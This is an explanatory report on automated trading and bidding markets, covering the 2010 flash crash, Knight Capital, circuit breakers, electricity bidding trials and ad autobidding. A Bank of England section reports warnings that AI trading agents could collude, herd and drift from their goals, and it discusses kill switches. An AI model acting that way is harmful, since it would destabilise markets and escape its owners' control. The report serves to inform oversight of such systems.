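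Fast market makers can make trading cheaper for small investors and more expensive for large ones. Brogaard and colleagues describe a similar result by Malinova, Park and Riordan, in which retail investors' costs rose after a change in message fees led fast firms to trade less. But small investors can also bear the higher costs of large ones, because many own most of their shares through pension funds. Someone who places a few trades a year but has a large pension could lose more through the fund than they save on their own trades.

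The evidence on institutions is mixed. In the 42 markets covered by *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, more algorithmic trading made large institutional orders cheaper to complete. The results may differ because institutions use algorithms themselves, to split up their orders and lower their costs. Other programs detect those orders and raise the costs, and a measure of all algorithmic trading combines both effects. The Canadian rule change is better evidence about fast market makers specifically, but it covers only one country.

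### Batch auctions in practice

The estimate that London's investors might save 17 percent if frequent batch auctions ended the races comes from a calculation, not a trial. Aquilina and colleagues remove the losses from sniping from the race model's equation for the spread. They assume that competition passes the whole saving on to investors and that the smallest allowed price step leaves room for the spread to narrow. If the spread can't narrow, investors would instead see more shares on offer at the same price. The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks of batch auctions, such as delays and the markup that private information makes possible.

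Real markets provide little evidence to check this against, because few exchanges clear all their trading in batches. Taiwan's stock exchange did so every few seconds until March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading. The pandemic disrupted markets around the world that month, so a simple comparison of spreads before and after would mix the two effects. Europe's periodic auctions are also hard to compare with continuous trading, because traders choose between the two, and those who choose the auction may have orders that would have been cheap to fill anyway.

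An exchange could produce much better evidence by copying the NYSE's 2003 rollout and moving some stocks to batch auctions first. It could choose those stocks by lottery and compare them with the ones not yet moved. Researchers would also need the failed messages to see whether the races had stopped or only moved to other exchanges. In 2021, Aquilina and colleagues reported that most regulators didn't collect these messages and that exchanges kept them inconsistently.

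The age of the data is another limit. The London records are from 2015 and most of the others are older, and firms have since shortened some races to nanoseconds. The records also predate trading by language models, which are far too slow to compete in such races. Faster programs could pick off some of their orders. If many people's agents buy the same share over several hours, their combined orders could resemble those of the Swedish institutions, and faster firms might learn to follow them.

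## Market crashes involving automated traders, and the safeguards against them

The savings that economists find in trading records are averages, which a few minutes of extreme price swings barely change. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of thirty large US companies lost about 600 points in five minutes. At its lowest it was down almost 1,000 points for the day, or about 9 percent, but twenty minutes later it had regained most of the 600 points. Traders call a steep fall that mostly reverses within minutes a flash crash.

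### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the US stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, investigated the crash. Their staffs released joint findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. A separate study, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts in the market where the steep fall began.

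That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies, or about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares can hedge by selling E-minis, which makes money if the market falls. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, so the exchange's records are complete.

Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed prices down. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. For every 100 contracts that the whole market had traded in the last minute, its program aimed to sell nine more. It ignored both the price and how quickly the sale was going.

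| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. Fast traders and other buyers take the contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. Traders who buy it sell matching shares, which fall as well. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders pass contracts back and forth, and the E-mini falls another 1.7%, to 1,056. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading. |
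| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares and funds collapse and then recover. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the fall. |

In the fifteen seconds before the pause, fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the joint report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. It mattered because the fund's program sold at a rate based on trading volume. About 55,000 contracts changed hands in those fifteen seconds. If that pace had lasted a full minute, 9 percent of the volume would have been almost 20,000 contracts, in a market with buyers for about 1,000.

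The five-second pause came from a safeguard called Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop orders, which automatically sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. If a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, the exchange stops matching trades. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day. CME Group, the exchange's owner, reported that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose 3.8 percent to 1,097 within three minutes.

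The stock market had a second crisis while the E-mini was recovering. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, many trading firms' systems paused automatically and withdrew their quotes because prices had moved too far. Firms that normally fill private investors' orders from their own holdings sent those orders to the exchanges instead. Some of the orders were matched with stub quotes, the one-cent bids and $100,000 asks that market makers posted when they had to quote but did not want to trade.

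Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later canceled them. If a private investor's stop order sold at 50 percent below the 2:40 price, the trade stood and the buyer kept the gain.

### What caused it

The regulators identified the fund's program as the trigger. CME Group (2010) objected that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while it was running. But volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so it can be high even when few buyers want to keep their contracts.

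Kirilenko and colleagues give a better measure. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held little, and called the 16 most active high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Over the four days they studied, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Between 2:32 and the pause, investors building up or selling off large positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. The fund's program alone had sold about 35,000 by then, roughly the whole difference.

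The other traders who absorbed most of the selling were probably buying E-minis and selling shares at the same time, to profit from any gap between the two prices. They carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

An earlier sale by the same fund company also suggests that its program contributed to the fall. According to the joint report, the company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in that sale, using people and programs that took price and time into account. On May 6 it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. However, it sold more than half of them after the pause, while the price was rising. The order was therefore most damaging when buyers were scarce, and its size alone can't explain the fall.

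The role of the fast traders is harder to judge. On the three days before the crash, they tended to buy in the same seconds as prices rose and sell as prices fell, while market makers did the opposite. They also made 58 percent of the immediate purchases just before the best ask rose, compared with their usual 34 percent. This fits the sniping of old quotes described by Budish and colleagues. The fast traders' pattern hardly changed as the market collapsed, but the market makers' pattern did. Trading that does little harm in a deep market can still do more harm when the market is thin. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

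The US Justice Department added another explanation in April 2015, when it charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with fraud and manipulation. The charges included spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them. For example, if the E-mini is at 1,150, a spoofer might post a large number of sell orders at 1,151. Other traders see many sellers and lower their prices. The spoofer buys at 1,149, cancels the sell orders and sells the contracts when the price recovers.

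On May 6, Sarao's program changed or replaced orders worth about $200 million some 19,000 times before canceling them. The CFTC held him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. But he had switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and his orders were worth a twentieth as much as the fund's. He may have helped thin out the buyers beforehand, but that doesn't mean he caused the crash.

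Kirilenko and colleagues also list studies that emphasize other causes. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between E-mini prices and share prices may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found signs that, hours before the crash, order flow was unusually risky for those quoting prices.

### What a case report can establish

Detailed records can establish the order of events and so rule out some explanations. One early theory blamed a mistyped order to sell Procter & Gamble shares, but those shares fell after the E-mini did. Records can also show who bought and sold, and how much, but not whether the crash would have happened without a given factor, such as the fund's order, because nobody can observe the same nervous market on May 6 without that order.

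Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every completed trade but not of orders that never traded, so they could not have seen Sarao's unfilled orders in their data. Their study is also not fully independent of the regulators' report, which drew partly on their early analysis.

Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012, is a much clearer case. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, the large US market maker had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained a function Knight had stopped using years before, and the new orders switched it on. The function kept buying and selling because it no longer received the count needed to detect when an order was complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

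The records come close to an experiment, because the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly and the eighth did not. When Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven, those servers began mishandling orders too. The effect on prices is also fairly clear, since in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made more than half of the trades. Other traders gained most of what Knight lost, so the error mainly transferred money to them, and the damage stayed largely within one company.

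On October 15, 2014, the market for US government bonds had a sudden rally rather than a crash. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose back, which means that prices rose and then fell, with no news to explain it. Staff from five US agencies examined detailed trading records and found no single cause. Automated trading firms accounted for more than half of the trading, and there were few orders in the book before the rally began, but neither fact explains why it started at 9:33.

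Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal" for automated markets. Gao and Mizrach, however, found sudden breakdowns in market quality for US shares in every year from 1993 to 2011, including years before most trading was automated. Breakdowns became rarer after new trading rules in the 2000s, except during the financial crisis, and 2010 did not have an unusual number.

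### Checks on orders and firms

The first safeguards act before an order reaches the market. A broker's software checks each order and rejects it if, for example, it is too large, too far from the current price or more than the client can pay for. Since 2011, the SEC has required such checks from US brokers with direct access to an exchange. Exchanges also run their own checks. CME Group says its credit controls, limits on order size and bands around the current price all worked as designed on May 6, 2010.

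Pre-trade limits are good at catching a single firm's mistakes if they are enforced automatically. The account where Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the company ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the agency's rule. The same limits would probably not have stopped the fund in 2010, because it meant to sell, could afford the trade, and used a program that split the sale into small orders. A minimum price or a maximum speed in that program would have helped more.

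After something has gone wrong, a kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones, either when someone presses it or when losses or positions pass a set level. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. If they had cut the firm's connection after two minutes, Knight would probably have lost only a small part of the $460 million.

The drawback of switching off a trading program is that it also stops supplying quotes. Firms that paused their systems on May 6 protected themselves, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. A switch that turned off many firms' agents at once could also leave shares without buyers unless it halted trading too. It would also leave half-finished trades, such as a purchase of E-minis without the matching sale of shares.

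### Price bands and trading halts

Price bands limit how far one security can move. US exchanges introduced the current system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, in 2013. It works as follows for a share in a large company:

1. The system calculates the average price over the last five minutes, say $50.
2. It sets a band 5 percent on either side, from $47.50 to $52.50, and blocks trades outside it.
3. If the lowest price any seller asks falls to $47.50, traders have 15 seconds to buy the shares on offer or cancel the orders.
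4. If they don't, trading in that share stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

The width of the price bands is different for small companies and cheap shares. With these bands, nobody could have sold a $50 share for a cent. But the bands can cause trouble when they halt trading in many securities at once. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares halted, traders could not easily work out what a fund holding them was worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

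Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent rule applies. The 2010 flash crash did not trigger a halt because the rules at the time required a 10 percent fall in the Dow.

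A halt gives people time to check their systems and find money to buy. The prospect of a halt can also speed up a fall, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6 percent, and a fund plans to sell tomorrow. If it expects a halt at 7 percent, it may sell now to avoid getting stuck, and its sale brings the halt closer.

The evidence points both ways:

- **The E-mini in 2010.** Prices turned within seconds of the pause, even though the fund kept selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' buying and selling followed prices differently after it. The timing is suggestive, but the market might have turned anyway.
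- **New York Stock Exchange halts in single shares.** Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared these with periods of similar price moves and no halt. On the first full day after a halt, volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. The exchange may have halted the shares whose value was most uncertain, which would explain part of the difference.
- **Taiwan.** Cho and colleagues (2003) found that share prices sped up as they neared the upper daily limit of 7 percent, but found only weak signs of this near the lower one.
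- **China in January 2016.** A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and for the day after 7 percent. The market hit both limits on two of the rule's first four days, each time falling from the first to the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the rule.
- **The United States in March 2020.** The 7 percent breaker stopped trading on four days, and the market never reached 13 percent. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market. It was assessing the exchanges' own rule, and had no comparable days without halts.

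China's limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had reason to sell quickly. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the last two cases, though the Chinese market also had many more private investors.

Halting one market may also disrupt others that rely on its prices. When the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar in early Asian trading on October 7, 2016, CME paused its currency futures, but trading between banks continued. A committee of central banks found no single cause, but it noted that some firms relied on the futures price for their own quotes, so the pause may have led them to withdraw.

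A trading halt helps if it brings in new buyers or lets someone correct a mistake. But if thousands of AI agents follow the same rule for cutting losses, they will still try to sell after a 15-minute halt. For that problem, the varied settings and slower orders in Kohli's simulations look more promising than a halt.

### The search for a crash caused by AI agents

None of the crashes above involved language-model agents. To show that such agents had moved prices, an investigator would need to know which orders they placed and how prices would have moved without those orders. Exchange records rarely show which orders came from such agents.

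The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry titled *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). The entry describes harm that "could plausibly" follow, not harm that has happened. It covers only this warning, so it doesn't rule out an incident elsewhere.

News about AI, however, has moved prices. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to Parliament in April 2026 that fears of disruption by AI had contributed to a fall in software companies' shares earlier in the year. Those investors were reacting to what AI might do to the companies, so the fall is not an example of AI agents causing a crash by trading.

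### How the Bank of England's view has changed

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system as a whole, has followed AI trading for several years. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, committee member Jonathan Hall discussed two ways firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. In April 2025, the committee wrote in the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could make markets more efficient, but that firms might take similar positions and all react in the same way under stress.

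In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in financial markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall named herding and closer links between important markets, such as the British government bond market, as things to watch.

The Treasury Committee then accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden rejected the charge in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), dated April 1. She said that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) contains the same assessment and the committee's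 request for more work on agents in payments and markets.

Breeden also described simulations, run with other countries' authorities, of when AI agents start to herd. The simulations test whether the agents' own reactions would make a shock worse and whether different goals would make them behave better, whereas stress tests usually check whether a bank would survive a given shock.

In June 2026, Breeden went further in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum. She still judged that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their goals drifted. The simulations, run with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, would explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to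 limit or stop trading when faulty AI models cause a collapse.

She added that having a person approve everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough, though Breeden's April letter had already promised to keep the approach under review. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

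In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The concern about collusion matches simulations by Dou and colleagues, in which programs learned to hold back their orders. The concern about liquidity recalls 2010, when some firms withdrew their quotes.

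The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) cites recent incidents that show how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Its summary links these incidents to cyberattacks and operational failures, not to market prices. It also warns that financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers. A faulty update from a shared supplier could cause an error like Knight's at many firms at once, and limits set separately for each firm would not account for the firms' combined trading.

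The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Its view of present use had therefore changed little in a year, but it had become more concerned about future use. It wants safeguards to increase as firms give their agents more authority, and notes that agents could collectively cause problems even if each one did what its owner intended.

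According to the same article, firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, on whose behalf and with what authority. Investigators of a future crash would need the same information, because the 2010 records identified accounts but not the software behind them.

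## Bidding agents that allocate electricity, contracts, advertising and computing

Electricity, advertising space and computer time, unlike shares, are lost if nobody uses them, so it matters more who gets them and when. Automated bidding can direct them to whoever needs them most. The gain may come from the agents, from the market's rules or from a central program that works out the best allocation, and few trials were set up to tell these apart.

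### Thermostats that bid

The Olympic Peninsula in Washington State depends on a long transmission line that comes under strain on cold mornings. Building power stations and lines to meet higher peaks can cost up to $2,000 per kilowatt, and much of that equipment runs at full capacity for only a few hundred hours a year. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial that tried to keep demand under a limit instead. The trial ran from early 2006 to March 2007 with 112 homes, five municipal water pumps, an office and laboratory site, and several generators. Thermostats in about 31 of the homes bid for electricity in a double auction held every five minutes.

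Residents chose a temperature and a comfort setting, and the thermostat calculated the bid:

bid = average price + k × σ × (T − T₀) / (T₁ − T₀)

T is the room's temperature, T₀ is the temperature the resident wants, and T₁ is the limit the resident will tolerate. The average price and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much prices vary, are calculated from the previous 24 hours of prices. The comfort factor k is higher for people who care more about comfort than cost.

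Suppose the average price is $50 per megawatt-hour, σ is 10 and k is 2. On a summer day the resident wants 70°F and will accept 76°F, and the room is at 73°F. The thermostat bids 50 + 2 × 10 × 3/6 = $60. After the auction, it applies the same formula in reverse to convert the market price into a new target temperature. At a price of $56 the target is 71.8°F, so the air conditioner runs. At $65 the target is 74.5°F, so the air conditioner stays off. As the room warms, the bid rises until it exceeds the market price and the air conditioner turns on. When power is short, the auction therefore allocates it to the rooms closest to their limits.

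These bids don't measure what cooling is worth to the resident. If the average price rose to $100 and σ to 20, the same room would bid $120, although the resident would be just as comfortable as before. Subtracting the market price from the bids therefore doesn't give the surplus, unlike in Smith's market, where the cards fix each buyer's valuation.

The pumps used a similar rule, based on the reservoir's water level instead of temperature. Their operators feared that the reservoirs would run low, so the pumps offered to delay pumping only while the water was within three feet of the top. Water heaters couldn't bid because the project didn't measure their temperature. They switched off at random, more often when the price was high.

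### Keeping demand under a limit

The auction could buy outside power at roughly the wholesale price, usually about $50, up to a limit the researchers set. While demand stayed below the limit, the market price stayed close to the wholesale price. When demand reached the limit, the price rose until enough thermostats and pumps delayed their power use. If the price rose far enough, usually to between $180 and $680, starting a diesel generator became worthwhile. Lights, refrigerators and other equipment outside the project's control always got power because the system bid $9,999 for them.

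Imports stayed under the limit in all but one of more than 100,000 auctions. Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that peak demand fell by about 5 percent when the limit was 750 kilowatts and by up to 20 percent when it was 500. Power drawn through the line at the weekly peak fell more, by an average of 19 and 30 percent respectively, because that measure also includes the generators' contribution.

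The researchers treated participants spread over several towns in more than one state as if they shared one power line. Except for one small turbine, the generators that sold power into the auction were simulated. The project controlled only about 75 kilowatts of equipment in the bidding homes, half the capacity of the five pumps.

The estimated reduction also depends on what demand would have been without the auction. Hammerstrom and colleagues estimated this from the bids by calculating which devices would have run at the average price. When the limit was too high to matter, this method put the peak about 5 percent higher with the auction than without it, which they couldn't explain. The 5 percent reduction under the 750-kilowatt limit is no larger than this unexplained increase, so only the 20 percent reduction is clearly larger than the method's possible error.

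During a very cold week in December 2006, however, few heaters could delay running, and demand fell much less. When the researchers raised the limit that Friday, demand stayed above its estimated normal level for almost half a day while homes warmed back up.

### Who saved money, and why

Hammerstrom and colleagues also compared four kinds of contract. Participants kept paying their usual electricity bills. Each month, the project put real money into an account for each participant on the three experimental contracts, deducted the cost of their electricity at the contract's prices, and let them keep what was left.

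| Contract | Price per kilowatt-hour | Average daily use, April to December 2006 | Saving compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | No experimental price | 47 kWh | – |
| Fixed price | 8.1 cents | 49 kWh | 2% |
| Time of use | About 4 to 5 cents off-peak, 12 to 13.5 at peak | 39 kWh | 30% |
| Bidding thermostats | Changed every five minutes | 47 kWh | 27% |

Homes with bidding thermostats used as much electricity as the control group, so their 27 percent saving didn't come from using less. The thermostats did move some heating to the early morning, when power was cheap, but not enough to visibly change the whole home's pattern of use. Most of the saving probably came from the price itself, which was usually close to the wholesale price of about 5 cents. Hammerstrom and colleagues concede that in winter it should have been higher than the fixed price but was not. A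 real electricity company would have lost most of what these customers gained.

Time-of-use homes paid prices that followed a published timetable, and their thermostats adjusted automatically without bidding. They were the only group whose peak-hour use fell consistently. They also brought in the smallest margin for the imaginary electricity company, so part of their saving was also a transfer from the company. Participants could ask for a particular contract, and thrifty people may have chosen this one. Unlike the auction, the timetable had the weakness that every home responded at the same moment, whether or not power was short.

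*Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control* (Chassin and Kiesling, 2008) concludes from the same project that such markets can match or outperform control by the electricity company. But the trial didn't test this comparison, because it had no group of homes that the company controlled directly.

### The Ohio auction

A later trial charged customers real prices under a tariff approved by Ohio's regulator. *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis* (Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues, 2014) covers about 200 homes whose thermostats bid for air conditioning in the summer of 2013. These homes paid about 5 percent less than similar homes on the standard tariff, although they used slightly more electricity. Part of the saving came from payments for cutting back during shortages, which the researchers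 created deliberately and often.

These artificial shortages exposed a flaw in the bidding rule, which makes thermostats respond less to high prices just after a shortage. A few hours of very high prices increase σ for the next day. In the example above, a price $10 above average normally raises the target temperature by 3°F, but if a shortage has pushed σ from 10 to 30, the same price raises it by only 1°F. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Transactive System* later found that the Ohio thermostats would perform better with a rule that more accurately reflected how much power they would use at each price.

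The trial included too few homes to show an effect on the grid, so Widergren and colleagues simulated wider participation. In their simulation, demand fell by about 5 percent during a three-and-a-half-hour peak when 35 percent of homes took part. In a simulation of a region the size of Texas, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory estimated that bidding devices would lower peaks by 9 to 15 percent and save $3.3 to $5.0 billion a year. Both simulations assume that far more people would take part than have in any trial.

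### Later trials that dropped the bidding

Boff, Somani and Widergren (2022) surveyed 24 field programs that used market methods to coordinate customers' equipment. Recent pilots in California and Illinois have mostly kept the automation and the changing prices but not the bids. Southern California Edison began a pilot in 2022 in which 40 customers could buy and sell electricity by the hour. Liu, Piette and colleagues report in *Scaling Dynamic Pricing* that the trading was a burden to administer and customers rarely used it, so the company removed it from the next version. Southern California Edison (2025) compared the bills of 22 customers and found that 9 had saved money, mainly because of the block of electricity each had reserved in advance, not their trades.

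By spring 2026, California's two large pilots had enrolled equipment that uses about 490 megawatts. Liu and colleagues warn that this figure measures how much demand could respond, not how much did. The state wants prices that vary over time to shift about 2,000 megawatts of demand by 2030.

The best comparisons come from two pilots that switched the automation on and off at random. Opinion Dynamics' *ComEd Whole Home Optimization Pilot M&V Executive Summary* (2026) covers 994 Illinois customers from July to October 2025. Software adjusted their thermostats and car chargers to hourly prices, except in every fourth week, when each home served as a control. Thermostats cut cooling by 10 percent in the most expensive hours, but there were only 29 such hours outside special events, so customers saved 18 cents per thermostat over the whole pilot. Most car owners already charged overnight, which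 left the software little to move. It shifted about half of the remaining charging out of the expensive hours and saved $2.61 per car.

On twelve afternoons when the company expected very high demand, thermostats cut electricity use by 29 percent. That should lower the next year's capacity charge, which depends on a customer's use at the grid's peak, by about $7 per thermostat. Society gains only if the grid then needs less equipment; otherwise, other customers pay the $7.

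Southern California Edison (2026) reported preliminary results from a similar test, in which customers didn't know when the automation was on. Electricity use between 4 and 9 p.m. fell by 28.5 percent per device, while total use hardly changed. This shift would save about $20 a year.

Together, the trials suggest that automation and changing prices can shift electricity use without any bidding. An auction has an added benefit when a local line has a hard limit, because the price rises only as far as needed to keep demand within it. To measure this benefit, a trial would have to compare bidding thermostats with thermostats that follow announced prices in homes on an overloaded line.

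### Suppliers that bid on bundles

An electricity auction has to finish within minutes. A company choosing suppliers for a year can let a computer search for much longer, and the offers can be more complicated. For example, if the company needs one truck from Chicago to Dallas and another from Dallas to Chicago, a carrier might make a single offer for both routes.

| Supplier | Chicago to Dallas | Dallas to Chicago | Both |
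|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $100 | $150 |
| B | $80 | – | – |
| C | – | $90 | – |

Two separate auctions would choose B and C for a total of $170. A combinatorial auction, which accepts bids on bundles, would choose A for $150. A can bid less because its truck doesn't have to come back empty. If the work would cost A $130, B $75 and C $85, choosing A saves $30 in trucks, fuel and drivers. The buyer gets $20 of this. Suppliers get the other $10, because A earns $20, while B and C would have earned $5 each.

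Suppliers and buyers can also attach conditions, such as a supplier's discount above a certain volume or a buyer's requirement to use at least two suppliers. The software can show what each rule costs. In the example, requiring two suppliers would exclude A's bundle and cost the buyer $20. Twenty routes can form more than a million bundles, so finding the cheapest combination of bids that covers every route takes specialized search programs.

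The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm founded CombineNet to run such auctions. By March 2005, one of its customers, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, had used the method to buy more than $3 billion of goods and services over two and a half years, according to *Changing the Game in Strategic Sourcing at Procter & Gamble*. The paper reports "recommended savings" of $294.8 million, or 9.6 percent. CombineNet later reported savings of more than $5 billion on over $40 billion of purchases by all its customers.

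A recommended saving is the gap between a baseline cost and the cost of the allocation that the software recommends. The buyer may end up saving a different amount, and the figure depends heavily on the baseline. If the two truck routes cost $200 last year and prices have fallen since, the bundle appears to save $50. Compared with separate auctions at today's lower prices, it saves $20. Only the second figure measures what the combinatorial auction adds. Part of that saving may still be a transfer from suppliers to the buyer, if the auction makes suppliers compete harder and accept lower profits.

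The food company Mars and IBM built an auction site that accepted bundled bids and quantity discounts. Hohner, Rich and colleagues (2003) argue in *Combinatorial and Quantity-Discount Procurement Auctions Benefit Mars, Incorporated and Its Suppliers* that simple auctions neglect the business constraints that matter when a company chooses suppliers.

In both cases, the gain came from letting suppliers describe which work they could do at low cost and from a central optimizer that used this information. Neither needed software agents that make their own decisions. An agent could help a small supplier price hundreds of bundles, but the optimizer would still choose the winners.

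### Advertising bids under a spending target

Online advertising relies much more on agents. When someone opens a web page or searches for a product, an auction decides which ads appear. An advertiser may enter too many auctions for a person to set each bid, so it gives an automated bidder a goal instead. In *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022), the standard goal is to maximize sales while keeping the average cost per sale at or below a target.

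Suppose the target is an average cost of $20 per sale, and four ads, each expected to bring one sale, cost $10, $15, $25 and $30. The bidder buys all four, because the two cheaper ads bring the average down to exactly $20. To win the $30 ad, it has to bid at least $30 per expected sale, well above the target. For an ad with a 2 percent chance of a sale, that means bidding at least 60 cents.

If each sale is worth $20 to the advertiser, buying all four ads makes no profit, while buying only the first two would have made $15. An advertiser who enters that $20 as the target will spend $80 instead of $25. A target of $13, which only the first two ads meet, avoids this. If a sale is worth $35, perhaps because customers come back, buying all four is the best choice, so the right target depends on the value of a sale.

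The same rule can send ads to advertisers who value them less. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who maximize profit do best by bidding what the ad is worth to them, so the ad goes to whoever values it most. Suppose instead that a shoe shop and a hotel both use automated bidders that can spend up to the total value of the ads they win. One ad is worth $100 to the shop and nothing to the hotel. Another is worth $1 to the shop and $100 to the hotel. The shop gets the first ad for nothing, so its bidder can bid $101 for the second, win it and pay $100. It has then spent $100 on ads worth $101, which its rule allows. The hotel can't bid more than $100 without breaking its own rule. The two ads are worth $101 to the shop, but they would have been worth $200 in total if the hotel had won the second.

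Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that once every bidder has settled on its best strategy, the ads shown are worth at least half of the maximum possible. Economists call the ratio of the maximum value to the value in the worst such case the price of anarchy, which here is 2. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves the same bound for auctions in which a shopping site shows several products, and proves that no better guarantee is possible there. The bound is for the worst case and doesn't estimate how much real auctions lose. It also assumes that bidders avoid plainly bad strategies, such as bidding less than an ad is worth for no reason. Without that assumption, nearly all the value could be lost, according to *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022).

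Changing the auction can reduce the loss. One proposal adds a bonus of c times the ad's value to each bid, which lowers the price of anarchy to (2 + c)/(1 + c). With c = 1 it is 1.5, so the ads are worth at least two-thirds of the maximum. In the example, the hotel's bid would count as $200 and the shop's as $102, so the hotel would win. This works only if the auctioneer knows what each ad is worth to each advertiser. Many auctions have also switched to first-price rules, in which winners pay their own bids, as Google's display ad exchange did in 2019. Results for second-price auctions don't automatically apply to them.

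Bidding agents probably create value in advertising. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) credits them with better performance, because they predict in real time which ads will lead to sales. A shoe shop that stops advertising to people who never buy shoes leaves that ad space to other advertisers. But most research on automated bidding is theoretical and doesn't show how much advertisers have gained or how the gain is split. The platform that sells the ads often runs the bidder too, as *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) describes. Such a bidder resembles what Shahidi and colleagues call a bowling-shoe agent, and the platform earns more when advertisers spend more.

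A good test would randomly assign advertisers to automated or manual bidding and compare their profits, not just the sales that the platform credits to its ads, since some of those customers would have bought anyway. It would also have to track competitors' profits, because an advertiser whose new agent wins ads from a competitor may gain only what the competitor loses.

### Markets for computer time

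Computer scientists have tried allocating machine time by bidding since the 1960s. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described a system at Harvard in which users bid for hours on a shared computer with an artificial currency. In such a market, users decide which of their own jobs are urgent, and those who can work at night leave the afternoon to those who can't. But someone still has to decide how much currency each user gets, so the most important choice about priorities is still made centrally.

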